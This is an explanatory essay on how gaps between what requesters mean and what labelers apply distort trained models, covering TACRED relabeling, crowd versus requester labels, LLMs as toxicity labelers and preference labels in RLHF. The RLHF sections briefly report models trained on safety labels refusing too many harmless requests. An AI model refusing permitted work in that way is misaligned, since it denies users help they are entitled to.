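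A requester can also create a mismatch after the labeling is finished. If 12 out of 20 labelers say they personally find a post hateful, then 60% is an accurate survey result. But a company might turn that result into the label "hateful" by majority vote and use such labels to train a model that enforces its content policy. The labelers understood the question and answered it truthfully, but nobody asked them whether the post breaks the policy. The model will learn to remove posts that most labelers find hateful, including posts that the policy allows.

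## What the gap does to a trained model in use

Before the carmaker installs the dog detector in a car, its developers check the test score. The same labelers labeled the test set, so the test counts "dog" as the correct answer for a stuffed toy, and the score doesn't reveal the misunderstanding.

A test that uses the labelers' labels also misleads developers when they compare models. Suppose detector A differs from the labels on 2% of photographs of every kind. Detector B rejects all toys and statues, as the carmaker would want, but is wrong on 3% of the other photographs. If toys and statues make up 8% of the collection, A scores 98% on the labelers' test and B scores 89.2%, so the developers would install A. By the carmaker's rule, however, A is right on 90.3% of photographs and B on 97.2%.

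### What relabeling did to TACRED scores

Labeling a test set again can reveal errors in it. Two teams did this for TACRED, a collection of 106,264 sentences for relation extraction, the task of identifying what relationship a sentence states between two things, such as a person and a birthplace or a company and its founder. Workers on Mechanical Turk chose from 41 relations or answered "no relation", which they did for about 80% of the sentences. The collection's makers checked 300 random examples and judged 93.3% of the labels correct.

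Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020), in *TACRED Revisited*, ran 49 models on the test set and on the development set, which developers use to tune their models. They selected about 5,000 sentences on which at least half of the models disagreed with the label. Annotators with a background in linguistics relabeled these sentences following the official guidelines. They changed 49.9% of the selected test labels and 52.1% of the selected development labels.

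The average F1 score of the 49 models on the test set rose from 62.1 to 70.1 without any retraining. F1 combines precision (the share of the relations a model reports that are correct) with recall (the share of the actual relations that it finds), and has a maximum of 100.

If workers make scattered mistakes but the models still learn the right rule, the test marks some of the models' correct answers wrong, and correcting it raises their scores. If the models have learned a misunderstanding that the workers share, correcting the test lowers their scores, as with detector A, whose score would fall from 98% to about 90%. The rise of eight points therefore suggests that the models had not learned many of the workers' errors.

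However, this way of choosing sentences favors a rise in the models' scores. It finds labels that differ from the models' predictions, but a model that has learned a misunderstanding predicts the same wrong label. Such cases are more likely to turn up in the control group, for which Alt and colleagues chose sentences where at least 39 of the 49 models had given the original label. Trained annotators revised 38 of the 427 control labels from the test set, or 8.9%.

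Some of the workers' errors look like misread definitions and others like plain slips. In one sentence, Alan Gross is arrested at the Havana airport, and workers originally labeled Havana as his city of residence. They may have taken "residence" to cover any city connected to the person. In another, Benjamin Chertoff is described as the cousin of Michael Chertoff, but workers did not originally label the relation "other family", which is hard to explain except as an oversight. Alt and colleagues did not count the errors of each kind.

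Alt and colleagues found 1,017 re-examined test sentences on which the models' most common answer still differed from the revised label. In 96 of these, the answer was a reasonable inference that the guidelines forbid, such as that people live in the city where they work, or that a spokesperson is one of an organization's top employees. Workers who had missed these exclusions would make the same inferences, so the models may have learned them from such workers. Alt and colleagues did not relabel the training set, so their data can't confirm this.

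Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021), in *Re-TACRED*, had crowd workers relabel all of TACRED, including the training set. The new labels differ from the old ones on 23.9% of the sentences. TACRED's creators had checked 300 examples and found 93.3% of the labels correct. Sampling error in a check of that size is only about three percentage points either way, so it doesn't explain the difference, and the two teams must have judged the labels differently.

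Stoica and colleagues call the 23.9% incorrect, but they had also changed some of the definitions. Under the new guidelines, any city where an organization has an office counts, not just the city of its headquarters. They also added an "identity" relation for sentences in which a name and a pronoun refer to the same person, such as "Holly" and "her". Such sentences make up nearly 10% of the collection, and their old labels varied between "other family" and "no relation".

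In other cases the workers could not give the right answer, because they saw only the relations that fitted the recorded types of the two entities, and some of those types were wrong. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, about 5% had a wrong type. For example, the data listed the Thomas More Law Center as a person.

The two teams also corrected some sentences differently. For a man described as "a native of Potomac", Alt and colleagues' annotators recorded Potomac as both his birthplace and his residence. Stoica and colleagues made a rule that "native" never indicates residence. Both choices are defensible, and a model that follows one will lose points on a test set that follows the other.

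Stoica and colleagues trained and tested three models on each version. They used only relations whose definitions had stayed the same, to separate the effect of the labels from that of the new definitions. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Old training labels, old test | New training labels, old test | Old training labels, new test | New training labels, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-LSTM | 72.3 | 65.9 | 74.8 | 77.6 |
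| C-GCN | 72.6 | 69.5 | 74.8 | 79.6 |
| SpanBERT | 75.0 | 72.2 | 78.9 | 84.9 |

The new training labels make every model better on the new test, with SpanBERT gaining six points, but seem to make every model worse on the old test. A team that paid for better training labels but kept its old test set would have concluded that the money was wasted.

All three models trained on old labels also gained precision and lost recall between the two tests. SpanBERT's precision rose from 74.7 to 84.9, while its recall fell from 75.3 to 73.7. Precision can rise because the models had found relations that the workers overlooked, while the new labels can lower recall by including relations that the models still miss. We would expect this pattern if some of the workers' omissions were scattered and others were regular enough for a model to learn.

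Other explanations are possible. The new collection leaves out more than 13,000 sentences, mostly because the highlighted words were ambiguous, so its test set may be easier. That would affect comparisons between the two tests but not between models on the same test. Stoica and colleagues also point out that "no relation" makes up 79.6% of the old labels and 63.2% of the new ones, which would make a model trained on the old labels favor that answer even if nobody had misread a definition.

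### When the requester labels the test set

In *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023), the requesters labeled the test set themselves, so that it would reflect what they meant. These were fourteen volunteers, who each received one visual concept, such as "gourmet tuna", "healthy dish" or "stop sign", and decided what it covered. The volunteer with "stop sign" accepted only real signs in traffic and rejected drawings, stickers and posters, reasoning that a self-driving car should react only to real signs.

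Each volunteer labeled 100 images, and the software trained a model on them. The software then searched for 100 more images for which the model's predictions were uncertain, and the volunteer labeled those too. After five of these rounds, the model had learned from 600 images. The volunteers also labeled separate test sets of 556 to 832 images.

For comparison, crowd workers labeled images for the same concepts, and a majority vote of three workers decided each label. They had better instructions than many labelers get, because the volunteers had written them after labeling images themselves and had included examples and notes on difficult cases. One set of models was trained on 600 crowd-labeled images and another on 3,000.

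Stretcu and colleagues divided the concepts into seven "hard" and seven "easy" ones. On the hard concepts, models trained on 600 of the volunteers' labels did better on average than models trained on 3,000 crowd labels, and the difference was large for "healthy dish". On some easy concepts, such as "hair coloring", models trained on the larger set of crowd labels did better. Stretcu and colleagues plot these results as curves and don't report a single number for the gap. *Modeling Collaborator* (Toubal, 2024) summarizes the study as showing that crowd workers struggled to label consistently with the user's definition, which describes the hard concepts better than the easy ones.

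Stretcu and colleagues conclude that volunteers' own labels are more useful when a concept is subjective, but their measure of difficulty is only a rough guide to subjectivity. They gave the concept's name alone to a model that could already match images with words, and called the concept hard if the model scored poorly against the volunteer's labels. A low score can mean that the volunteer used the word unusually. This may be why "stop sign" counts as hard, although most people would agree on what a stop sign is.

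The score, which is the area under the precision-recall curve, also depends on the share of test images that belong to the concept. A model that ranks images at random scores roughly that share, which was 27% to 44% for the hard concepts and 42% to 67% for the easy ones. Some concepts may therefore have looked hard just because they had fewer positive examples. This weakens the claim about subjectivity, but it doesn't affect the comparison between volunteers and crowd workers on the same concept.

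In that comparison, the software chose new images based on each model's uncertainty, so the volunteers' models and the crowd's models were trained on different images. Some of the gap may come from the choice of images rather than the labels.

Crowd labels were still useful as a supplement to volunteer labels. When Stretcu and colleagues added 500 crowd-labeled images to the training of models that had learned from 600 volunteer labels, average performance improved again. This makes sense if volunteers and crowd workers agreed about most images, because the extra labels would teach the model more about the cases they agreed on.

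### Models that judge more harshly than people

Scattered errors may partly cancel out, but a gap between two rules can push a model's errors in one direction. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) studied this with four invented sets of rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules on dogs and a forum's rules on comments. Each set prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Labelers from Mechanical Turk judged 2,000 images or comments for each set of rules, with 20 people in each group judging each item.

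One group reported whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a labeler reported at least one feature. The other group read the rule and answered whether the item broke it. The two methods should give the same result, because an item breaks the rule exactly when it has at least one of the features.

The group that only checked features produced more violations. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, labelers who had read the rule were also less likely to report that the feature was present. Another group checked features after learning the setting, such as an office or a school for the clothes, and its answers still differed from those of the people who judged the rule.

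Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who judge violations give the benefit of the doubt in close cases. A mistake about whether someone broke the dress code could harm that person, whereas calling a skirt short by mistake only describes it wrongly.

The researchers then trained models on each group's labels and tested them against the judgments of people who had seen the rule. In all four settings, models trained on the feature labels were less accurate and wrongly reported violations more often. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from adding 20% to 40% label noise to the training data or removing 50% to 95% of the data. On the forum comments, switching to a larger language model raised accuracy by 2.12%, while keeping the small model and training it on labels from the rule question raised it by 5.54%. Results on the comments varied a lot between training runs, so these two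 figures are less certain than the overall pattern.

All the labelers understood their question. The mismatch came from using their answers about features to decide about violations, which affects the model in the same way as a misunderstanding would. A school that used such a model to enforce its dress code would accuse more students than its own staff would.

The model is too harsh only if the staff's judgment is the standard. Balagopalan and colleagues chose that standard because such systems are meant to reproduce human judgment, but they leave open whether people should judge the facts first and then apply the rule mechanically. A school that wants its code applied to the letter might prefer the feature labels, and would then find a model trained on the other labels too lenient.

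### Signs in deployment

A model in use receives unlabeled inputs, and a company may have no test set that follows the intended concept. But when labelers have misunderstood the task, the model's errors tend to follow a recognizable pattern.

The model makes these errors with high confidence. Detectors usually give a probability with each label. In the carmaker's training data, every toy has the label "dog", so the detector learns to give that label to toys with a probability close to 100%, perhaps higher than for a real dog in fog. If the car runs a second check only when the probability is low, that check will not catch these errors.

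Majority voting can make a model confident even when labelers disagree. If 70% of labelers count toys as dogs and the carmaker records one answer per photograph, a well-calibrated detector will give toys about a 70% probability of being dogs, which indicates some doubt. If the carmaker instead records the majority answer from many labelers, almost every toy is labeled "dog" and the data no longer show the disagreement.

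The errors also cluster in one kind of case that can be described in a few words, such as "toys and statues". But clusters can have other causes. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh, 2022) describes an audit of commercial programs that classify faces by gender. The error rate was below 1% for light-skinned men and as high as 35% for dark-skinned women. Groh links this to collections of mostly light-skinned faces, which is a problem with the choice of photographs, not the meaning of the labels.

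Users may complain about mistakes that seem obvious to them but don't show up in the test results. A driver whose car brakes for a bronze dog outside a shop can see at once that something is wrong. But if a developer looks up statues in the test set, they will find that the detector matched the labels on nearly all of them, and may decide that the driver's experience was a rare accident.

Errors are more frequent where disputed cases are common, as in the shopping center. If the detector's output differs from the labels on 2% of photographs of every kind, its error rate by the carmaker's rule is about 3% on a highway where 1% of photographs show toys or statues. On a shopping street where 25% do, the error rate is 26%. A carmaker that tests mostly on highways would hardly notice the problem.

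A drop in accuracy in a new place is by itself weak evidence that labelers misunderstood the task, because models often do worse on new data even when the labeling rule stays the same. Groh cites researchers who built new test sets for the image collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as possible. The models they tested still lost between 3% and 15% in accuracy, and the researchers found no obvious change in the images to explain the drop. A misunderstanding is more likely if the overall error rate rises with the share of one kind of case while the error rate on all other cases stays about the same.

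Rare disputed cases can cause more harm than common ones. The carmaker's labelers also rejected wolves and foxes, which appear in far fewer photographs than toys. Failing to brake for a wolf can cause a collision, while braking for a toy is usually a nuisance.

Retraining on more labels from the same labelers doesn't stop the complaints, even if the test score rises. The overall error rate might fall too, because the new labels help with ordinary photographs. Results for the hard concepts in Stretcu and colleagues' study are consistent with this, as five times as many crowd labels did not make up for the difference between what the requester and the crowd meant.

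### Tracing a failure back to the instructions

The effects are clearest in experiments, where researchers know what each group of labelers read and can compare models trained on different labels. To show that misread instructions caused a failure in a released product, an investigator would need the inputs the model got wrong, the labels on similar training examples, the version of the instructions the labelers used, and evidence of what the requester meant at the time.

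Companies don't always keep this information. An interviewee told Saeeda and colleagues that carmakers' requirements may be incomplete or altered by the time they reach annotators. Another said teams that label data themselves often share details in meetings without writing them down, and then forget them. The study also lists poor record keeping as a recurring problem in the industry, because it prevents people from tracing why an annotator chose a label.

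Other interviewees described misunderstandings that could easily affect a car. One project asked annotators to mark "relevant" pedestrians without strictly defining the word, so it was unclear whether a pedestrian on a scooter counted. Another used a list of categories from the United States that did not include trams. An expert at a supplier, who reviewed the study's list of errors, warned that systematic errors cause models to learn incorrect patterns. But these are practitioners' accounts of what goes wrong and what they expect to follow. Saeeda and colleagues don't trace any particular misread instruction to a failure on the road, and the reviewers encouraged further studies of real-world failures.

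Outsiders have even less information. Balagopalan and colleagues note that developers of automated decision systems disclose little about how they collect labels. They strongly suspect that companies routinely use labels that only record facts to train systems that judge violations, but they say the lack of information makes this difficult to prove.

A company that finds the cause has reasons to keep it private, since customers or courts might hold the mistake against it. A company can also fix the problem without identifying the cause, for instance by hiring new labelers and giving them better examples. If it reports the failure, it may mention only that the car braked for a statue, which could just as easily result from a learned shortcut or a lack of training photographs. The number of published cases would therefore be a poor guide to how often misunderstood instructions cause failures.

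## Language models as labelers, and labels that train language models

A requester can also send its data to a language model instead of an annotation company, with the labeling instructions in the prompt. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on this use of language models in the social sciences. Of these, 85 recommended it, at least under certain conditions, and 48 of the 85 did not address validating the model.

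A language model learns how people use words such as "toxic" from an enormous amount of text, and later stages of its training add people's ratings of its answers. Although it doesn't get tired or skip parts of the guidelines, the meaning it has already learned can affect how it applies the requester's definition.

### Nine models and five meanings of "toxic"

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested what happens when the two meanings differ in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*. They used nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama and Mistral, and five labeled datasets. The datasets were social media posts labeled for hate speech (Twitter Hate), social media posts labeled for offensive language (OLID), chat from online games (GameTox), comments on Fox News stories, and forum comments (Jigsaw).

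Each model labeled 1,000 randomly chosen texts from each collection under several prompts. The simplest prompt gave only the name of the task. Others added the collection's own definition, four labeled examples, or both. A further set of prompts used a definition written for a different collection in place of the right one.

Average accuracy was 80.3% with the task name alone, 82.0% with the right definition, 81.5% with four examples and 81.6% with both the definition and the examples. Accuracy here means agreement with the existing labels, which may not follow the definition.

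### One insult under two rules

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, a plain-language account of the work, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) give the example of a player who writes "you are awful at this" to another. The table applies four definitions from their experiment to this message and two others. CONDA is another collection of game chat, from which they took only the definition.

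| Message | GameTox | CONDA | OLID | Twitter Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are awful at this" | Toxic: insults a player | Toxic: insults a player | Offensive: an insult | Not hate speech |
| "Damn!" after a lost round | Unclear | Not toxic: aimed at nobody | Offensive, if "damn" is a swear word | Not hate speech |
| An insult about a player's religion | Toxic | Toxic | Offensive | Hate speech |

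Suppose a game company wants to remove insults but copies the Twitter definition into its prompt because it looks thorough. That definition explicitly excludes insults that don't target an identity group, so a model that applies it will label "you are awful at this" and thousands of similar messages as acceptable.

In the experiment, six of the models labeled GameTox messages under the Twitter definition and matched 85.0% of the labels. They matched 90.9% under the OLID definition, which is also wrong for GameTox but does cover insults. A literal reading of the Twitter definition would have produced a larger gap. Toxic messages make up 42.5% of GameTox. If the sample had the same mix, models that were wrong on 15% of all messages must have marked at least about 65% of the toxic ones as toxic. Attacks on identity are only one of five kinds of toxic message in GameTox, so they probably don't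 account for that many. The models seem to have only partly followed the substituted definition, possibly because the prompt still asked for the collection's own label, a word with a familiar meaning.

The reverse mistake lowered accuracy more. Accuracy on Fox News comments, where the intended concept is hate speech, was 78.4% with the Twitter definition and 61.6% with the CONDA definition, which also counts sarcasm and veiled insults.

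### Comparing a model's description with the definition

Casanova and colleagues wanted to know whether models label better when the meaning they have learned is closer to the requester's. They measured closeness as follows:

1. They asked the model to describe, in its own words, what content qualifies as the concept.
2. A separate program, called a sentence encoder, converted the description and the collection's definition into two lists of numbers, a and b. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
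3. They calculated the cosine similarity of the lists, a·b / (|a| |b|), which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.
4. They repeated this with six encoders and took the average, which they call definition-specific familiarity.

They then added a sixth collection and compared familiarity with accuracy across 54 model-collection pairs. Some collections are easier than others for every model, so they first removed the average differences between collections. The remaining correlation was 0.41 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.62), so familiarity accounts for about a sixth (0.41² ≈ 0.17) of the variation in accuracy between models on the same collection. The correlation was 0.62 when the prompt included four examples.

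The researchers also tested whether models did well because they had memorized the texts. They gave each model the first 40% of a text and compared its continuation with the original. Once they removed the differences between collections, models that reproduced more of the text did not label more accurately.

The familiarity result is only a correlation, as Casanova and colleagues acknowledge. A generally better model might both write a fuller description and assign better labels, even if neither caused the other. An encoder may also rate "insults count even if they don't target a group" and "insults don't count unless they target a group" as similar because they share a subject and most of their words, even though the gaming insult would get opposite labels under the two definitions. A requester can calculate familiarity before labeling anything, but a high score doesn't show that the model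 agrees with the requester about disputed cases, which matter most.

### How many errors another prompt corrected

The rescue rate is the share of a model's initial errors that it corrects under a later prompt. Casanova and colleagues report a rate of 34.8% overall, ranging from 27.8% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 44.2% for Mistral-Small-24B. Larger models were not consistently easier to correct.

According to a note in the paper's appendix, the 34.8% figure pools all the later prompts, including those with definitions from other collections. The plain-language account presents it as the effect of improved prompts, but some of these prompts had the wrong definition, so the figure could understate what a good prompt achieves.

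Other numbers in the paper allow an estimate for the right definition alone. Adding it changed 11.3% of the labels and raised average accuracy by 1.7 points, from 80.3% to 82.0%. There were only two possible labels, so each change either corrected an error or created one:

corrected + created = 11.3
corrected − created = 1.7

By this calculation, the right definition corrected the labels on 6.5% of texts and introduced errors on 4.8%. The models had initially mislabeled 19.7% of texts, so the definition corrected 33% of their errors (6.5/19.7), which supports the claim that about two-thirds remain. It also introduced about three new errors for every four it corrected.

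Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the collections' own labels, and no prompt should fix those. Other errors occur because the text lacks context. The models were least confident about fragments of game chat such as "noob" and "bot", which could be insults or ordinary remarks depending on what came before.

The models also gave each answer a confidence score from 0 to 100. Later prompts corrected 51.8% of errors with scores of 60 to 70, but only 20.8% of those with scores above 90. A requester who rechecks only low-confidence answers would miss the errors that later prompts corrected least often.

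Follow-up prompts did not help much. In a separate test with six of the models, the researchers tried to correct a sample of initial errors by adding examples, then the right definition, then a request to reconsider, showing the models their earlier answers each time. After all three steps, the models had corrected 18.7% of the errors, and 8.5% of those made with high confidence. A single new prompt had corrected more, about a third, perhaps because the follow-up prompts included the models' previous answers. The comparison is rough because the samples differed.

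The limits vary by task. On two other collections, one on irony and one on whether a sentence is subjective, average accuracy rose from 65.1% to 68.5% with a definition and to 78.8% with four examples. The examples corrected 45.0% of the initial errors. All nine models came out between 2023 and early 2025, and newer ones may respond better to instructions. But *Something Just Like TRuST*, which introduces a collection of about 300,000 toxicity labels, found that current reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did not reliably improve results. Smaller language models trained further on labeled examples did better than large ones, but a model trained this way also learns any misunderstanding in the labels.

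### Confidence under the wrong definition

The next table gives averages for each definition that Casanova and colleagues put in the prompt. A negative bias means that models marked too few texts as toxic, and a positive bias means that they marked too many.

| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy | Bias (points) | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collection's own | 82.0% | reference | 88.1% |
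| Fox News hate speech | 82.6% | −7.2 | 90.6% |
| Twitter Hate | 78.5% | −12.1 | 88.1% |
| GameTox | 79.6% | +0.5 | 86.5% |
| OLID | 81.9% | +5.1 | 89.1% |
| Jigsaw | 81.1% | +8.8 | 85.0% |
| CONDA | 76.4% | +13.1 | 88.5% |

The models marked fewer texts under narrow definitions and more under broad ones. But their confidence stayed between 85% and 91% under every definition, compared with 87.0% without one, and was highest under one of the wrong definitions.

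Casanova and colleagues call this a calibration failure but explain why it is unsurprising. The number measures the model's confidence in its answer under the instructions it has, not whether those instructions match what the requester meant. The prompt often lacks the information needed to determine that, and the carmaker's labelers had the same problem.

In the table, the Fox News definition averages 82.6% on the texts it is wrong for, against 82.0% for the right definitions. Casanova and colleagues conclude that a wrong definition can sometimes match the model's learned concept better, but the two averages cover different texts. Only the 82.0% includes Fox News comments, which the Fox News definition is right for and which are among the hardest texts in the experiment.

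They also overstate how much more definitions matter than models. They compare a 17-point range in accuracy between definitions with a 5-point range between models, but the 17 points come from Fox News comments, where definitions mattered most. In the other four collections, the best and worst of the substituted definitions were 6 to 8 points apart. The average across all five is about 9 points, which is still more than the difference between models.

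### When the labels decide a research question

Researchers often use labels to compare groups, for instance to find out whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's. In that case a different applied concept can change the answer as well as the accuracy. Suppose a researcher compares two forums:

| | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with ordinary insults | 20% | 8% |
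| Posts that attack someone's identity | 2% | 6% |
| "Toxic" under a gaming rule | 22% | 14% |
| "Toxic" under a hate-speech rule | 2% | 6% |

Forum A is more toxic under the gaming rule, and Forum B is more toxic under the hate-speech rule. If the researcher meant one rule and the model applied the other, the study would reach the opposite conclusion even though the labels were perfectly consistent.

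Baumann and colleagues measured how often conclusions change when language models replace people as labelers. They took 37 labeling tasks from published social science studies and had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, once with the original labels and once with each model's labels.

The measure of risk averages two error rates. One is how often a model's labels produce a significant difference when the original labels don't. The other is how often they miss a difference found in the original labels or reverse its direction. The risk averaged 31% for the most capable models and 50% for the smallest. Choosing conclusions at random would give 62.5%, if half the choices were "no difference" and the rest were split equally between the two directions. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humor to over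 65% for classifying ideology or the framing of an issue under some settings.

A researcher who wants a particular result can exploit this. By choosing among the models and prompts they tested, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Where a real difference existed, they could hide it in 98.1% of cases and reverse its direction in 68.3%. They call choices that lead to a wrong conclusion "LLM hacking", whether or not the researcher intends to mislead.

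Not all of these errors come from a misunderstood concept. The strongest predictor of error was how close a result was to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Near that threshold, a few changed labels can move a result across it, and error rates approached 70%. The original labels could also have produced a different result with another sample of texts. But the study excluded items on which the human labelers disagreed, so the risk may be higher in projects that keep unclear cases.

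The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the variation in risk that the statistical model explained. This is compatible with the toxicity experiments, where changing the definition had a large effect, because the two studies varied different things. Baumann and colleagues compared reasonable ways to ask for the same task, many of them paraphrases, while Casanova and colleagues swapped in definitions with different meanings. Together the results suggest that rewording a prompt has little effect on average, although it can still change a close result, and that changing the concept the prompt describes has a large effect.

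### Labels that train language models

Developers can also use labels to train the language model itself. After a model has learned to continue text, they usually train it further to give answers that people approve of. A preference label records which of two or more answers to the same request a labeler prefers.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used human labels to train InstructGPT. The company hired 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers and ranked answers from the model. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score that predicts labelers' preferences. OpenAI then trained InstructGPT to produce high-scoring answers.

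The usual formula for a reward model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 60% of labelers prefer A, the best-fitting score difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, which reflects how divided the labelers were. But the next stage of training rewards the model for producing the higher-scoring answer, so it may learn to give A far more than 60% of the time. Like a majority vote, this can turn a moderate tendency among labelers into nearly uniform behavior.

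Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits InstructGPT to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the labelers and the researchers. They also asked labelers who had produced no training data to compare answers, and this second group preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, at about the same rate as the first. InstructGPT had evidently learned more than the habits of 40 individuals. But agreement between labelers doesn't establish that either group understood OpenAI's criteria as the company meant them.

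OpenAI's instruction to put helpfulness first, discussed in the grocery store case, applied only to the training data. For the final evaluation, it told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when the criteria conflicted. Labelers who followed both instructions would prefer one answer in training and another in evaluation. This is concept shift without a misunderstanding, because OpenAI gave both instructions. Unlike the carmaker's test set, OpenAI's evaluation could reveal answers that training had wrongly encouraged.

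### The wrong hotline

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a later OpenAI paper, describes labelers filling a gap in their instructions. When ranking answers to messages about self-harm, some labelers favored those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions.

These labelers were probably trying to choose the most caring answer. Including a hotline number makes sense if the labeler pictures an American user, but a ranking doesn't show which user the labeler had in mind. A reward model trained on such rankings would learn that the number itself makes an answer better. Mu and colleagues write that labelers with underspecified instructions may have to rely on personal biases, which can make models overly cautious or judgmental. Fixing this often means collecting or relabeling data, which is slow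 and expensive.

Replacing human labelers with a language model does not help if the instructions stay vague. Mu and colleagues make this point about Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares answers using a list of written principles. A principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful. In VentureBeat's *AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research*, Lilian Weng of OpenAI argued that people can't really follow an instruction to pick the safer answer either, because "safe" is subjective. Requesters who define it more narrowly, she said, end up with the same rules they would give to a model.

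### Written rules in place of case-by-case labels

Mu and colleagues propose a method that starts from those narrower rules. It breaks a policy on how the model should respond into statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". Rules then rank the combinations of these statements. For a request the model should refuse, the best answer declines without judging the user, one that declines but judges is worse, and one that complies is unacceptable.

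A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. The training program adds these estimates to the score from an ordinary reward model:

R_total = R_rm + Σ wᵢφᵢ

Here R_rm is the ordinary score, which reflects only how helpful labelers found an answer. Most of the φᵢ are the grader's probabilities, and the weights wᵢ set how much each φᵢ counts. The developers fit these weights to sets of answers that a language model wrote to follow the rules to different degrees.

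The researchers, who were the requesters here, labeled 518 answers themselves to check their labeler, the grader, and refine its prompts. The largest grader was right on 93.6% of the judgments and the smallest on 43.8%, so different models given the same written rules produced very different labels.

On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the model trained with rules scored 97.1 out of 100. One trained on people's safety labels scored 91.7, and one trained only to be helpful scored 95.8. The safety labels had made the second model refuse too many harmless requests. The comparison changed several things at once, including who judged the answers and how their judgments entered the training, so clearer instructions to the labelers might have closed some of the gap. OpenAI said it had been using the method in its products since the launch of GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Rule-Based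 Rewards*.

Developers can read written rules, argue about them and change one without relabeling thousands of answers. But someone still has to anticipate each case. A rule that answers about self-harm should acknowledge the user's feelings doesn't cover the American phone number, so the grader would approve an answer that acknowledged those feelings and gave that number. Mu and colleagues also assume that the people responsible have already agreed on a policy. Agarwal and colleagues' work on systematization suggests that requesters often skip this step when they evaluate AI systems.

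Even a settled policy can be worded so that labelers interpret it differently and assign different labels. The last part of the GameTox definition covers any message that "harms reasonable enjoyment of the game". That could include messages from a player who swears after losing, one who gloats after winning, or one who keeps giving unwanted advice. A language model will label each case, and the requester won't learn that the definition was ambiguous unless the prompt offers "unclear" as an answer.

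The toxicity experiments contain a small natural test of wording. The Fox News and Twitter definitions both limit hate speech to attacks on identity, which implies that other insults and profanity do not count, but only the Twitter definition makes this explicit. On the three collections where both definitions were wrong, accuracy was 1.5 to 2.5 points lower with the Twitter definition. All three collections count some ordinary insults as toxic or offensive, so applying the hate-speech rule more strictly would lower accuracy. The gaps are small and the definitions differ in other ways, but the results suggest that models follow an exclusion more closely when it is stated than when they have to infer it.

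## Finding the gap and closing it

A requester can only write an exclusion such as "toys don't count" after noticing that somebody might count toys. The most direct way to find such misunderstandings is for the requester to label some of the data and compare the answers with the labelers'.

### The requester's own sample

Suppose an engineer who knows what the carmaker's detector is for picks 100 photographs at random and marks each one "dog" or "no dog" before looking at the existing labels. Seeing the labels first could sway the engineer, because people tend to go along with an answer they can see, as raters did when a machine had labeled a picture "canoe".

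If disputed cases make up a share d of the photographs, the chance that n random photographs include none of them is (1 − d)ⁿ.

| Share of disputed cases | Chance that 100 items include none | Items needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% | 36 |
| 2% | 13% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 598 |
| 0.01% | 99% | about 30,000 |

If 8% of cases are disputed, the carmaker will almost certainly find some. But a requester who finds no mismatch in 100 items can only conclude that disputed cases probably make up less than 3% of the data. Estimates of the share are also rough, since eight disputed cases in 100 are compatible with any share from about 4% to 15%.

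Some mismatches are slips by the engineer or the labelers, so the engineer should check whether the mismatches have something in common. Eight photographs of toys and statues suggest that the labelers follow a different rule, while unrelated photographs suggest carelessness.

The carmaker can also use the engineer's answers to test the model. If the model was not trained on the photographs, the share on which it and the engineer disagree estimates its error rate under the carmaker's rule. For this test, the photographs should come from the places where the cars will drive, because disputed cases may be more common there than in the collection.

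### Searching for borderline cases

Most photographs in a random sample are clear cases, such as terriers and empty parking lots. An engineer who suspects a problem with toys can instead search the collection for toy dogs and see how the labelers marked them. If half the search results are disputed cases, ten results have a 99.9% chance of including at least one. If disputed cases make up 0.5% of the collection, ten random photographs have only about a 5% chance.

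However, the search doesn't show how common disputed cases are. The engineer searched for toys, so half the results might be disputed regardless of whether toys make up 8% of the collection or 0.08%. To estimate the share of toys, the carmaker has to count them in a random sample. Labelers can help with the count, since "Does this picture show a toy or a statue?" leaves less room for misunderstanding than the original question.

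### Software that looks for wrong labels

Software can also choose which labels to check. The method in *Confident Learning* (2019) compares the labels with a model's predictions:

1. A model estimates the probability of each label for every item. To keep it from repeating a label it has memorized, the estimate for an item comes from a version of the model that did not train on that item.
2. The program uses these probabilities to estimate how often items of each true class carry each label. This gives ρ, the overall share of wrong labels.
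3. For each item, the program takes the probability of the recorded label and subtracts the highest probability of any other label. In a collection of n items, it flags the ρn items with the lowest results.

The method assumes class-dependent noise, where the chance of an error depends only on the true class. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) defend this assumption in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* on the grounds that a tiger, for example, is more likely to be mislabeled as a cheetah than as a CD player. But the assumption also implies that all tigers are equally likely to be mislabeled, whereas the carmaker's labelers mislabel every toy and no parking lots.

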